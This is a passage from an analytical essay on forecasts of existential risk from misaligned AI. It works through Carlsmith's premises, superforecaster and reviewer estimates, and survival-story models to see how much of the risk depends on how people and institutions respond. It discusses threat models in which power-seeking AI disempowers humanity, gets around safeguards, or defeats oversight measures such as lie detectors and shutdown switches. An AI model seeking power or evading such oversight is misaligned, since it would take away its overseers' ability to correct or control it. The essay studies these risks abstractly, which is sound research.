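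The median expert put the baseline annual risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if LLMs reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

If AI companies stopped their models from giving any dangerous help, the risk would fall from 1.5% back to 0.3%, but no lower, because people could still cause an epidemic without the models. Measures further along the chain could do more. For example, requiring every company that makes synthetic DNA to check its orders for dangerous sequences would also hinder people who had never used an LLM. According to the think-tank essay, a US government plan for AI mentioned this kind of screening, but it still isn't compulsory.

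Because these are annual risks, the speed of the response matters too. The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 14% at 1.5% a year and about 3% at 0.3% a year. If companies and governments took three years to remove all the added risk, the ten-year chance would be 6.4% (own calculations, which treat the years as independent). That is more than double the risk if they acted at once, though still less than half the risk if they did not act.

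The danger may grow more slowly than the help that better models give. In a later exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a randomised trial of whether access to LLMs improves people's laboratory skills. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of a large human-caused outbreak would only double. Laboratory skill is one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak, and the others would remain.

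None of these numbers can be used to measure the effect of human response on takeover risk. In the biological case, people misuse AI systems that may be perfectly obedient, and the safeguards work at identifiable points, such as the model's answers and the DNA order. A misaligned system might itself try to get around the safeguards. The study is more useful as an example of how to ask the questions. If experts on misalignment estimated the risk from systems of a given ability, first with today's precautions and then with much better ones, readers would no longer have to guess how much the estimates depend on the human response.

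### Estimates that already count on a response

Some published estimates assume a particular human response, and others include the forecaster's best guess about how people will respond. Greenblatt's 75% is the first kind, because it applies only if hardly anybody makes an effort. Carlsmith's 5% is the second kind, because his 40% for disempowerment already allows for people stopping a disaster after it has begun. If a trillion-dollar failure always led to disempowerment, his total would be 12.8%. Everything that might prevent such a failure from leading to disempowerment, including good luck and the machines' own limits, therefore lowers his total by at most 7.7 points (own calculations).

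In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI* quotes his starting point, a chance of roughly one in two that AI agents able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. If misaligned AI causes a catastrophe only if such agents arrive, the chance of catastrophe once they exist is about one in five (own calculation).

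Ord's estimates, including the one in five, allow for the possibility that humanity comes to take these risks very seriously. His numbers would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual, with concern and resources staying at their present level. He thinks those higher numbers would have been misleading, since people will probably respond as the danger grows.

He gives a rough idea of the difference for all existential risks combined. He writes that humanity was heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects it to remove one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, this lowers the risk from one in three to one in six. He doesn't say whether the same halving applies to AI. If it does, his figure for AI under business as usual would be about one in five, and the response he expects would lower it by ten percentage points.

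Much of the gap between Ord's one in ten and Greenblatt's 75% could come from their different assumptions about human effort. The two figures also describe different events over different periods. It would be fairer to compare Ord's one in ten with Greenblatt's average over all five plans, or Greenblatt's 75% with Ord's figure for a world that makes almost no effort.

Surveys often don't specify what human response to assume. When a question simply asks for the probability of a catastrophe, the answer should account for the expected response. But a worried researcher might easily estimate the risk if nobody does anything, while a colleague with the same beliefs allows for new laws and gives a much lower number. Some of the spread in such surveys may come from this confusion.

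The assumption also affects how a reader should use the number. Suppose a minister reads that the risk from AI is one in ten, decides this is tolerable and cancels the government's safety programme. If the forecaster was counting on that programme, the estimate no longer applies. A campaigner can make the opposite mistake by promising that ordinary efforts will bring the risk below one in ten, although the estimate already includes them. Ord says that humanity could get below his figures by outperforming his expectations, so only efforts beyond those he expected would bring the risk below them.

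## How the structure of the argument changes the institutional share

The benefit of a better human response also depends on whether it could prevent a catastrophe by itself or only alongside good engineering. Two forecasters might agree on how likely institutions are to act well and how likely alignment research is to succeed, yet disagree on how much of the risk is institutional because they combine the two probabilities differently.

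Suppose alignment research has a 70% chance of success, institutions have a 50% chance of doing their part, and neither affects the other (the numbers are invented). There are then four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | If survival needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and institutions both succeed | 35% | Survival | Survival |
| Only research succeeds | 35% | Catastrophe | Survival |
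| Only institutions succeed | 15% | Catastrophe | Survival |
| Both fail | 15% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

If humanity survives only when both research and institutions succeed, the risk is 65%. Perfect institutions would save humanity in the cases where only research succeeds, cutting the risk by 35 percentage points. Perfect research would do the same where only institutions succeed, cutting it by 15 points. These reductions total 50 points rather than 65 because neither improvement alone would help in the cases where both fail.

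If either success is enough, the risk is only 15%, and perfecting either one removes all of it. Each therefore contributes 15 points, and the two contributions add up to 30, twice the total risk. Similarly, if a house burns down because the smoke alarm and the sprinkler both failed, we can't divide the damage between them, because either device could have saved the house.

The institutional share therefore depends on what we assume about research. When survival needs both research and institutions to succeed, perfect institutions would remove 35 of the 65 percentage points of risk, or 54%, if research stays as it is. If research were already perfect, the remaining risk of 50% would be entirely institutional, which is 77% of the original 65. When success in either is enough, the share is 100% if research stays as it is and zero if research is already perfect. Averaging the two shares gives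 65% when both are needed and 50% when either is enough, but this is only an accounting convention. A government that wants to know what it would gain by acting needs the figure for research as it stands.

### What must go wrong and what must go right

In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, so the estimated risk falls to zero if either alignment turns out to be easy or people always stop a disaster in time.

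Soares thinks Carlsmith should also ask what has to go right. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives an example in which humanity survives only if people have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might put these conditions at 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers are illustrative, and Soares says they aren't his own.

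With these numbers the risk is 77.5%, and no single improvement removes most of it (own calculations). A perfect research culture would remove 15 percentage points, certainty that alignment is easy would remove 7.5, and certainty of having enough time would remove 22.5. The institutional share therefore depends heavily on whether time counts as technical or institutional. If governments could secure enough time by slowing AI down, people would control two of the three conditions, research culture and time, and meeting both would remove 52.5 points.

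Lifland similarly objected that the six premises lead readers to think about a single system. He offers an analogy from board games, where good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, such a position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, while less dangerous systems help with alignment research and watch for dangerous ones.

Carlsmith's model can accommodate this point, because a single premise may cover many things that must go right. To prevent disempowerment, people have to correct every failure that could lead to it. If there are ten such failures and people have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, they have only a 35% chance of stopping all ten (own calculation). A forecaster's view of whether people would cope will therefore change from "probably" to "probably not" if she pictures all ten failures instead of one, even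 though her opinion of the people is the same.

Carlsmith told Lifland that a full account of how humanity reaches a good future would be too broad for his report, since it would have to cover the misuse of obedient AI systems and dangers unrelated to AI. He also doubts that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions. For example, it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

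Both doubts are reasonable, and a forecaster may be unsure which structure applies. In the two-condition example, if she thinks survival is equally likely to require both successes or just one, her risk estimate is 40%. Perfect institutions would lower it to 15%, and perfect research would lower it to 25%. If she changed her mind only about the structure, her estimate could move anywhere between 15% and 65%. It would have the same range if institutions went from useless to perfect, but Carlsmith has no separate premise for the structure.

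### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also worries that multiplying probabilities across a long list of premises makes estimates too low. The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the problem, is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the other two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

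Silver may have been right that the nomination was unlikely at the outset. He probably set the probabilities for the later stages too low, because a candidate who has survived four stages is likely to be stronger than he first seemed. Forecasters make this mistake when they judge a late premise without considering what follows if the earlier ones are true. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. To match the markets, Silver would have needed about 80% and 90% for the last two stages, which many people would have thought overconfident.

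If a forecaster puts every premise near 50%, her total depends mostly on the number of premises. Three premises give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, and suspects that the format influenced it more than the evidence did. When Soares tried both formats himself, his answers multiplied to 77% for a three-premise version of the argument and 69% for all six premises, even though he was watching for this effect.

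The fallacy probably affects the institutional premises more than the others, because high-impact failures and disempowerment come late in Carlsmith's list. A forecaster estimating the probability of disempowerment has to assume that the earlier premises are true, which implies worse institutions than she would otherwise expect. If she uses her ordinary opinion of governments anyway, her estimate will be too low, and her total will rely on an institutional response that the earlier premises make less likely.

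The discrepancy can be large. Kokotajlo's values for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the total risk at 65%. In his review, he raised the same worry about long chains of premises, and part of the gap may come from catastrophes that the six premises don't cover. Too much optimism about the human response can't explain the whole gap, because he had already given 90% for high-impact failures and 95% for disempowerment. Raising both to 100% would increase the product only to 51% (own calculation).

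Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, also gave an overall probability that differed from the product of their probabilities for the premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's argument. In May 2023, their median probabilities for the premises multiplied to about 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%.

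This gap doesn't prove that any of the forecasters made a mistake, because the product of the median premises can differ from the median total. Suppose Ann gives two premises 90% and 20%, Ben gives them 20% and 90%, and Carl gives both 20%. Multiplying each person's premises gives totals of 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. Each forecaster is consistent, and the gap appears only when their answers are combined. Kokotajlo's gap needs a different explanation, since he is one person.

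The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, well above both earlier figures. Some of the difference must come from the extra 130 years, so the comparison is only weak evidence that fewer steps lead to higher estimates.

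The wiki entry quotes Yudkowsky's advice to give up this way of reasoning altogether, which seems too drastic. Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many separate things to happen. His example was lightning striking someone while a shark eats them, shortly after they win the lottery. Merging these events into one premise wouldn't make the story more likely and would hide how much has to happen.

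*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that lists of alternatives can mislead in the opposite direction. Giving each of ten independent routes to catastrophe a modest 10% chance produces a total of 65% (own calculation). Soares has a similar complaint about an appendix in which Carlsmith restates his argument in terms of survival. If any one of six things can save humanity, moderate guesses about each will push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. He therefore thinks rewording the argument helps only if it also considers several things humanity might need at once.

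Breaking an estimate into steps at least lets other people check it. Readers could not have worked out from Kokotajlo's 65% alone how little of it depends on his remaining hope for the human response. When the product of a forecaster's step probabilities differs from her direct estimate, she should publish both and explain the difference, since either could be wrong.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research needed to make it that powerful. If AI does become extremely powerful, humanity can still survive through alignment, where the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals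 do.

The ban is the most clearly institutional of these. Cappelen and colleagues think it would need decision-makers to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. The plateau is mostly technical, although they note that scientific progress also depends on money, talent and the norms of researchers.

Alignment and oversight each rest on both technical and institutional premises. Alignment here requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy humanity, and the three philosophers suggest that people could improve the odds by treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights. If harmless systems left Earth to explore space, AI companies would go back to building ones they could use, which could undo the technical success. Oversight requires lie detectors and shutdown switches that work, as well as people who use them properly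 and don't give up some control to get a more powerful system.

The calculation multiplies the chances that each of the four fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table gives the chances of success that the paper's five imaginary forecasters assign to each, and the last column shows the risk if a ban were impossible.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk | Risk with no chance of a ban (own calculation) |
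|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27.0% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The numbers are illustrative and aren't evidence of how likely a ban is, but they show that the value of a ban depends on the forecaster's other beliefs. If the strong optimist lowered his chance of a ban from 90% to 10%, his risk would rise ninefold, but only from 0.01% to 0.09%. If the pessimist raised hers from 10% to 90%, her risk would fall by the same factor, from 65.6% to 7.3%. In percentage points, the pessimist's change is more than 700 times as large as the optimist's (own calculations).

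Although this approach begins with survival, it has the same structure as Carlsmith's, because any one of the four is enough for survival. If a ban were certain, the risk would be zero in every row of the table, and the same is true of perfect alignment. Asking how humanity might survive therefore doesn't answer Soares's objection by itself, but it shifts the burden to people who think the risk is tiny, who must now say which of the four they are counting on. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80% needs at least a 75% chance of alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

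Each of the four is harder to rely on over the long period they consider. They want humanity to survive for thousands of years, and they point out that no ban prompted by an accident has shaped a technology for that long. Even if oversight had only a 1% chance of failing in each century, it would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 years (own calculation). Because their estimates cover such a long period, they can't be compared with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

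The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may be incomplete, which would make the calculated risk too high. For example, aligned AI systems might hold misaligned ones in check without human help. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound and are willing to add this fifth possibility. They doubt that the overestimate is large, because someone who lists the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party has usually included the real one. That seems too confident for a forecast over thousands of years, because people have far less experience with such forecasts than with parties. If the moderate optimist gave the fifth possibility a 30% chance when the other four had failed, her risk estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 4.4% (own calculation).

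Carlsmith's product, by contrast, is a lower bound on the risk. Both methods can also leave out institutions. The survival-story calculation omits any way people might save humanity that isn't on its list, and Carlsmith's omits any way they might fail that isn't among his premises.

### Beliefs that affect several premises

The two-condition example has so far assumed that research and institutions succeed or fail independently. They are linked for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in AI abilities like Aschenbrenner's "foom", because it would leave less time both to solve alignment and to correct failures.

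Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. In a slow one, she gives research a 90% chance of success and institutions an 80% chance. In a fast one, she gives them 50% and 20%. Her averages are still 70% and 50%, exactly as before, but the risks have changed (own calculations from invented numbers):

| | If survival needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Treating research and institutions as independent | 65% | 15% |
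| Allowing for takeoff speed | 59% | 21% |
| Certain of a slow takeoff | 28% | 2% |
| Certain of a fast takeoff | 90% | 40% |

If technical and institutional success are positively correlated, the risk is lower when survival needs both, because the successes tend to occur together. The risk is higher when either is enough, because the failures also tend to occur together. In a model like Carlsmith's, where either is enough, ignoring such correlations tends to make the total risk estimate too low.

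If this forecaster became certain of a fast takeoff, her estimate of the chance that institutions succeed would fall from 50% to 20%, even though she had learned nothing about governments. Anyone who saw only those two figures would conclude that she had lost confidence in institutions. Her belief in a fast takeoff would also lower her estimate for research, so it would count under both the institutional and research headings.

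Carlsmith suggested that fast takeoff or general incompetence in society might link his premises. But he noted that the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how well society responds, so a forecaster's answers to those two questions may be linked only through her sources. For instance, if she comes to trust Yudkowsky's judgment, she may become more pessimistic about both. Her risk estimate would then rise because of a belief about Yudkowsky, which is neither a technical nor an institutional premise.

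Technical success can also make institutional failure more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Without the measure, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may barely change the chance of a ban.

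Sometimes it is unclear whether one premise makes another more or less likely. Two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, argue that rapid automation could cause enough social unrest to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest in one country puts little pressure on other governments, and that people will find it harder to give up AI once the economy depends on it. A forecaster who expects rapid automation could therefore reasonably raise or lower her estimate of the probability of a ban.

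Carlsmith's remedy is to make the shared factor a separate premise. The forecaster would first estimate how likely a fast takeoff is, then judge research and institutions separately for each speed. She would change only the weight on each speed if she revised her view of takeoff, and only her 80% and 20% estimates for institutions if she revised her view of governments. If she came to trust governments more and raised those estimates to 90% and 40%, that change alone would lower her risk estimate from 59% to 49.5% when survival needs both successes, and from 21% to 15.5% when either is enough (own calculations).

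## Where the gap between forecasters lies

Carlsmith's 2021 values for his six premises multiply to about 5%, and the superforecasters' values multiply to about 0.2%. To find how much of this gap comes from premises about people, we have to divide it among the six. Percentage points are a poor unit for this, because each premise's share depends on the order in which we replace Carlsmith's values with the superforecasters'.

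How much of the gap between two forecasters is attributed to each premise can depend on which premise is changed first. Suppose Maya and Tom each estimate risk by multiplying the probabilities they give two premises. Maya gives them 40% and 20%, so her estimate is 8%. Tom gives them 20% and 5%, so his is 1%. If Maya adopts Tom's figure for the first premise and then for the second, her estimate falls by four points and then by three. If she adopts his figure for the second premise first, it falls by six points and then by one.

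Ratios don't depend on the order. Maya's estimate is eight times Tom's because her first figure is twice his and her second is four times his. An eightfold gap is three doublings, one from the first premise and two from the second, so a third of the gap comes from the first premise and two thirds from the second. Logarithms extend this counting to ratios that aren't neat doublings, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If two forecasters give a premise the values *a* and *b*, and their totals are *A* and *B*, the premise's gap share is

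ln(*a* / *b*) / ln(*A* / *B*).

The shares always add up to 100%, but a premise's share is negative when the forecaster with the higher total gives it the lower value.

### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

The superforecasters' values come from Good Judgment's two-stage review, for which Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, independently gave their forecasts and wrote reviews. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and change their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round in May 2023, it reported the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

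The last three columns are own calculations.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | His value divided by theirs | Natural logarithm | Gap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.21 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.12 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −0.37 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.60 | 0.96 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8.00 | 2.08 | 65% |
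| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 0.86 | 27% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.21% | 24.6 | 3.20 | 100% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which by themselves would make their estimate twice his. They were much less worried about the last three, so their final estimate was about 25 times lower than his.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters roughly agree about how likely an enormous AI disaster is, and disagree mainly about whether it would go on to disempower everybody. The running product of Carlsmith's values gives a 13.5% chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' values give 10.4%. For the loss of all human power, the figures are 5.4% and 0.5%.

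The narrow sorting counts only high-impact failures and disempowerment as institutional, and these two premises account for 95% of the gap. The broad sorting adds incentives and alignment difficulty, and the four premises together account for 79%. The broad figure is lower because the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the two added premises, which narrows the gap.

The catastrophe premise accounts for another 27% of the gap. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters about this premise because he sees it as largely philosophical. Without this premise, the gap shrinks from 25-fold to about tenfold. The 40% median may combine two groups with very different views. In the 2022 round, the median for this premise was 20% among the ten superforecasters with AI expertise and about 95% among the other eleven (own calculation). The superforecasters may have disagreed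 about whether a future run by AI would be bad, or some may have misread the question.

Other answers also suggest misreading. One of the AI experts gave 15% for disempowerment and 10% for catastrophe, but 15% for the whole argument. If the last two values are conditional on what came before, the whole argument can't be more likely than 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5%. Another expert gave 5% for the whole argument, though their last two values allowed at most 0.3%.

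The gap shares also apply only to the products of the premise estimates. The superforecasters' direct estimate for the whole argument, 1%, is only five times lower than Carlsmith's 5%, which is half the gap in the table on a logarithmic scale. Discussion moved the products and the direct estimates in opposite directions. Between 2022 and 2023, the superforecasters' medians shifted further from Carlsmith's on all six premises, with disempowerment falling from 13.5% to 5%, but their direct estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Some of these changes may be due to the people who joined later.

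### Capable institutions or weak machines

The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment could mean they expect people to stop a disaster in progress, or they expect the machines to be too weak to finish what they started. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems excludes very weak ones, but a system could design weapons better than anyone alive and still be unable to take over the world.

The superforecasters' answers to a separate question suggest that they did have fairly limited systems in mind. They gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but gave AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then. If AGI would always count as an APS system, at most half of the futures with APS systems also contain AGI. Carlsmith notes that the figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but leaves open whether they differ enough to explain such a large gap.

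If only AGI could disempower humanity, and it exists in half of the futures the superforecasters considered when they gave their 5%, their figure for the futures with AGI would be 10%. Carlsmith's 40% would then be four times theirs instead of eight. The futures without AGI would therefore account for one of the three doublings between 5% and 40%, or a third of the gap on this premise (own calculation). This is a generous allowance, because a trillion-dollar disaster would make it more likely that the systems involved were very capable, and Carlsmith's 40% also averages over weaker and stronger systems.

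The 2070 deadline matters too. The superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, so most of the probability they gave to AGI by 2070 falls after 2043. Someone who expects capable systems in 2065 could give a low figure for disempowerment by 2070 without having any faith in governments. This explanation fits FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which found that sceptics and concerned experts disagreed less about AI risk over longer periods.

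That collaboration also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change each group's estimates. The sceptics' most important cruxes were about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment and alignment research. Few of these cruxes were about how governments would behave, so the sceptics may have been waiting mainly for evidence about machines. But the sceptics were a different group from the superforecasters and answered different questions, so the two groups' reasons may differ.

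The individual superforecasters differed a lot in where they expected danger to stop. One gave 100% for both alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but only 20% for disempowerment. This person was sure that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage if the earlier premises held, but thought humanity would probably keep its power even then. Another also gave 100% for alignment difficulty, but 0.001% for high-impact failures. To give such a low figure, this forecaster must have been nearly certain that something would prevent the damage, whether regulation, careful developers or the limits of the systems themselves.

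The superforecasters with AI expertise had a similar pattern on average. Their median for alignment difficulty in 2022 was 65%, but their median for high-impact failures was only 13.5%; the others' median was 40% for both (own calculations). These superforecasters evidently expected safety for reasons other than easy alignment. The remaining explanations are human caution and modest capabilities, and the numbers alone aren't enough to separate them.

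A forecaster might also reach a low figure without deciding what would stop a disaster. One critic, who has discussed AI with some superforecasters, says they argued mainly from base rates, such as how rarely a new technology has threatened humanity with extinction. Past technologies were limited in power, and people also managed them, so a base rate combines technical and institutional reasons for safety. A forecaster who relies on it can reasonably say 5% without knowing how much each kind of reason contributes. The critic thinks the comparison is wrong because advanced AI would be more like a new species than an ordinary technology.

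### Whom to trust on these premises

Critics of the superforecasters' numbers point out that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. If this criticism applies only to timelines, it has little effect on the gap, because raising the superforecasters' timelines figure from 80% to 100% would lift the product of their estimates only from 0.21% to 0.26% (own calculation). But if they gave low values for disempowerment because they expected weak machines, they would have to raise those values too, which could change the gap substantially.

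A defender of the superforecasters replies that forecasting AI catastrophe also requires judgment about regulation and how quickly technology spreads, and nobody has a proven record on all of these. If superforecasters gave low values because they expect governments to respond well, their experience with geopolitical questions is at least somewhat relevant, although a trillion-dollar AI disaster is very different from the events they usually forecast. Which experts deserve more weight therefore depends partly on why the superforecasters' values were so low.

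Another complaint is that many superforecasters don't know the arguments. A former employee of Metaculus, a forecasting site, reports that forecasters often knew almost nothing about the case for AI risk and had little interest in it. This complaint applies less to Good Judgment's panel, because its original members had to review Carlsmith's report.

Carlsmith changed his mind only slightly. The written reviews he had engaged with hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions without arguments he found persuasive. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. But he accepts that the superforecasters' estimates are evidence. He would have become more worried if their estimates had been higher than his, so he thinks he has to become somewhat less worried because they were lower.

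### The spread among Carlsmith's reviewers

Besides the superforecasters, the people who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy offer another comparison. Nine of them, including the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Christian Tarsney, gave a value for every premise. The products below were calculated here and can differ from the overall estimates the reviewers gave.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
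|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
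| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Similar totals can come from very different beliefs. The software engineer and the philosopher David Wallace, who isn't in the table because he gave no value for catastrophe, both put the overall risk at 2%. But Wallace gave 10% for timelines and 95% for high-impact failures, while the engineer gave 90% and 10%. Wallace thinks humanity is fairly safe because the machines probably won't exist by 2070, and the engineer thinks so because people will probably prevent serious failures. Since their totals are the same, dividing the gap between totals can't show this disagreement.

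With ten people there are 45 pairs to compare, so a single measure of the whole spread is more convenient. Let *x*₁ to *x*₆ be the logarithms of one person's six values, and let *L* be their sum, which is the logarithm of that person's product. The variance of *L* across the group then splits exactly into six parts:

Var(*L*) = Cov(*x*₁, *L*) + Cov(*x*₂, *L*) + … + Cov(*x*₆, *L*).

A premise's share is its covariance with *L* divided by the variance of *L*. It is large when people disagree a lot about the premise and those who give it low values also tend to have low totals. Estimates for the incentives premise, for example, range from 50% to 90% if we leave out Thorstad, but the two people who gave 50% have middling totals, so that disagreement explains little of the overall spread.

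The next table gives the shares for Carlsmith and his reviewers, with and without Thorstad, and for 19 of the 21 superforecasters in the 2022 round (all own calculations). The other two are missing because one gave no figure for alignment difficulty and the other gave 0% for disempowerment, which has no logarithm.

| Premise | Nine people, without Thorstad | Ten people, with Thorstad | 19 superforecasters |
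|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% | −2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 47% | 3% |
| High-impact failures | 17% | 6% | 45% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 0% | 21% |

No premise dominates among the nine. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each explain about a quarter of the spread, and the two also had similar swings when each moved across the reviewers' range. Adding Thorstad changes the result because his total is so extreme that he alone accounts for 78% of the variance. The second column therefore mostly describes how Thorstad differs from everyone else.

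Thorstad's reasons appear to be mainly technical. In his 2024 paper on power-seeking, he accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this shows AI systems will seek it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, someone would have to show that AI systems will want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

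Thorstad also objects that many arguments for AI risk imagine systems clever enough to defeat all of humanity, yet too simple to understand or care about the reasons not to. He adds that some of the modelled dangers have easy technical fixes, and that the mathematical results assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgment. This last objection concerns human conduct, but the others concern what the machines will be like. The paper criticises other people's arguments without defending a particular probability, so it only partly explains why he put alignment difficulty as low as 0.1%.

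### The results under both sortings

| Comparison (own calculations) | Narrow sorting | Broad sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith and the superforecasters' 2023 medians | 95% | 79% |
| Carlsmith and eight reviewers, without Thorstad | 42% | 69% |
| Carlsmith and nine reviewers, with Thorstad | 42% | 99% |
| 19 superforecasters in 2022 | 78% | 79% |

The 99% is the least trustworthy figure in the table. It is so high because the broad sorting counts alignment difficulty as a human premise, and Thorstad gives that premise a very low value, which seems to reflect his view of machines. The figure therefore does not show that the reviewers disagree almost entirely about people.

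The figures for the nine forecasters are steadier than we might expect from such a small group. If we leave out one forecaster at a time, the narrow share stays between 39% and 51% and the broad share between 65% and 78%. If we add Wallace and drop the catastrophe premise for everyone, the shares are 38% and 69% (own calculations). But Kokotajlo, Lifland, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel together account for 91% of the variance, so the results depend heavily on why two unusually worried people differ from two unusually relaxed ones.

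Extreme answers have a similar effect among the superforecasters. Three of the 19 have products below 0.001% and together account for nearly two thirds of the variance. Without them, the narrow share falls from 78% to 72%, and the broad share rises from 79% to 85% (own calculations). With or without these three, the superforecasters disagreed with one another mostly about high-impact failures and disempowerment, and hardly at all about incentives.

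The difference between 42% and 78% may not reflect a general difference between two kinds of expert, because neither group is a random sample. The reviewers, several of whom worked on AI risk, were divided about the technology as well as the response, while the superforecasters were divided mainly about the response. But Open Philanthropy sought out the reviewers, and nine different people could have produced a different split. The two groups also answered at different times. Carlsmith's own values date from 2021, and Levinstein's review appeared in 2023.

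A larger problem is that high-impact failures and disempowerment are mixed premises. When Aschenbrenner gives disempowerment 20% and Kokotajlo gives it 95%, they disagree about both how well people would respond and how suddenly AI might become overwhelmingly capable. Under the narrow sorting, the whole difference counts as human. If, for illustration, half the difference on each premise were about machines, the narrow share for the nine would fall from 42% to 21%.

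No later group appears to have published values for all six premises, and the reviewers' disagreement about timelines is probably the most out of date. That disagreement comes mainly from Aschenbrenner's 25% and Garfinkel's 30%, and both would probably give higher figures now because AI has advanced so quickly since they answered. If all nine reviewers had agreed on timelines and kept their other values, the narrow share would be 56% instead of 42%, and the broad share 87% instead of 69% (own calculations). In that case, faster technical progress would have reduced a disagreement about machines, and the premises that involve human conduct would account for more of the remaining disagreement.
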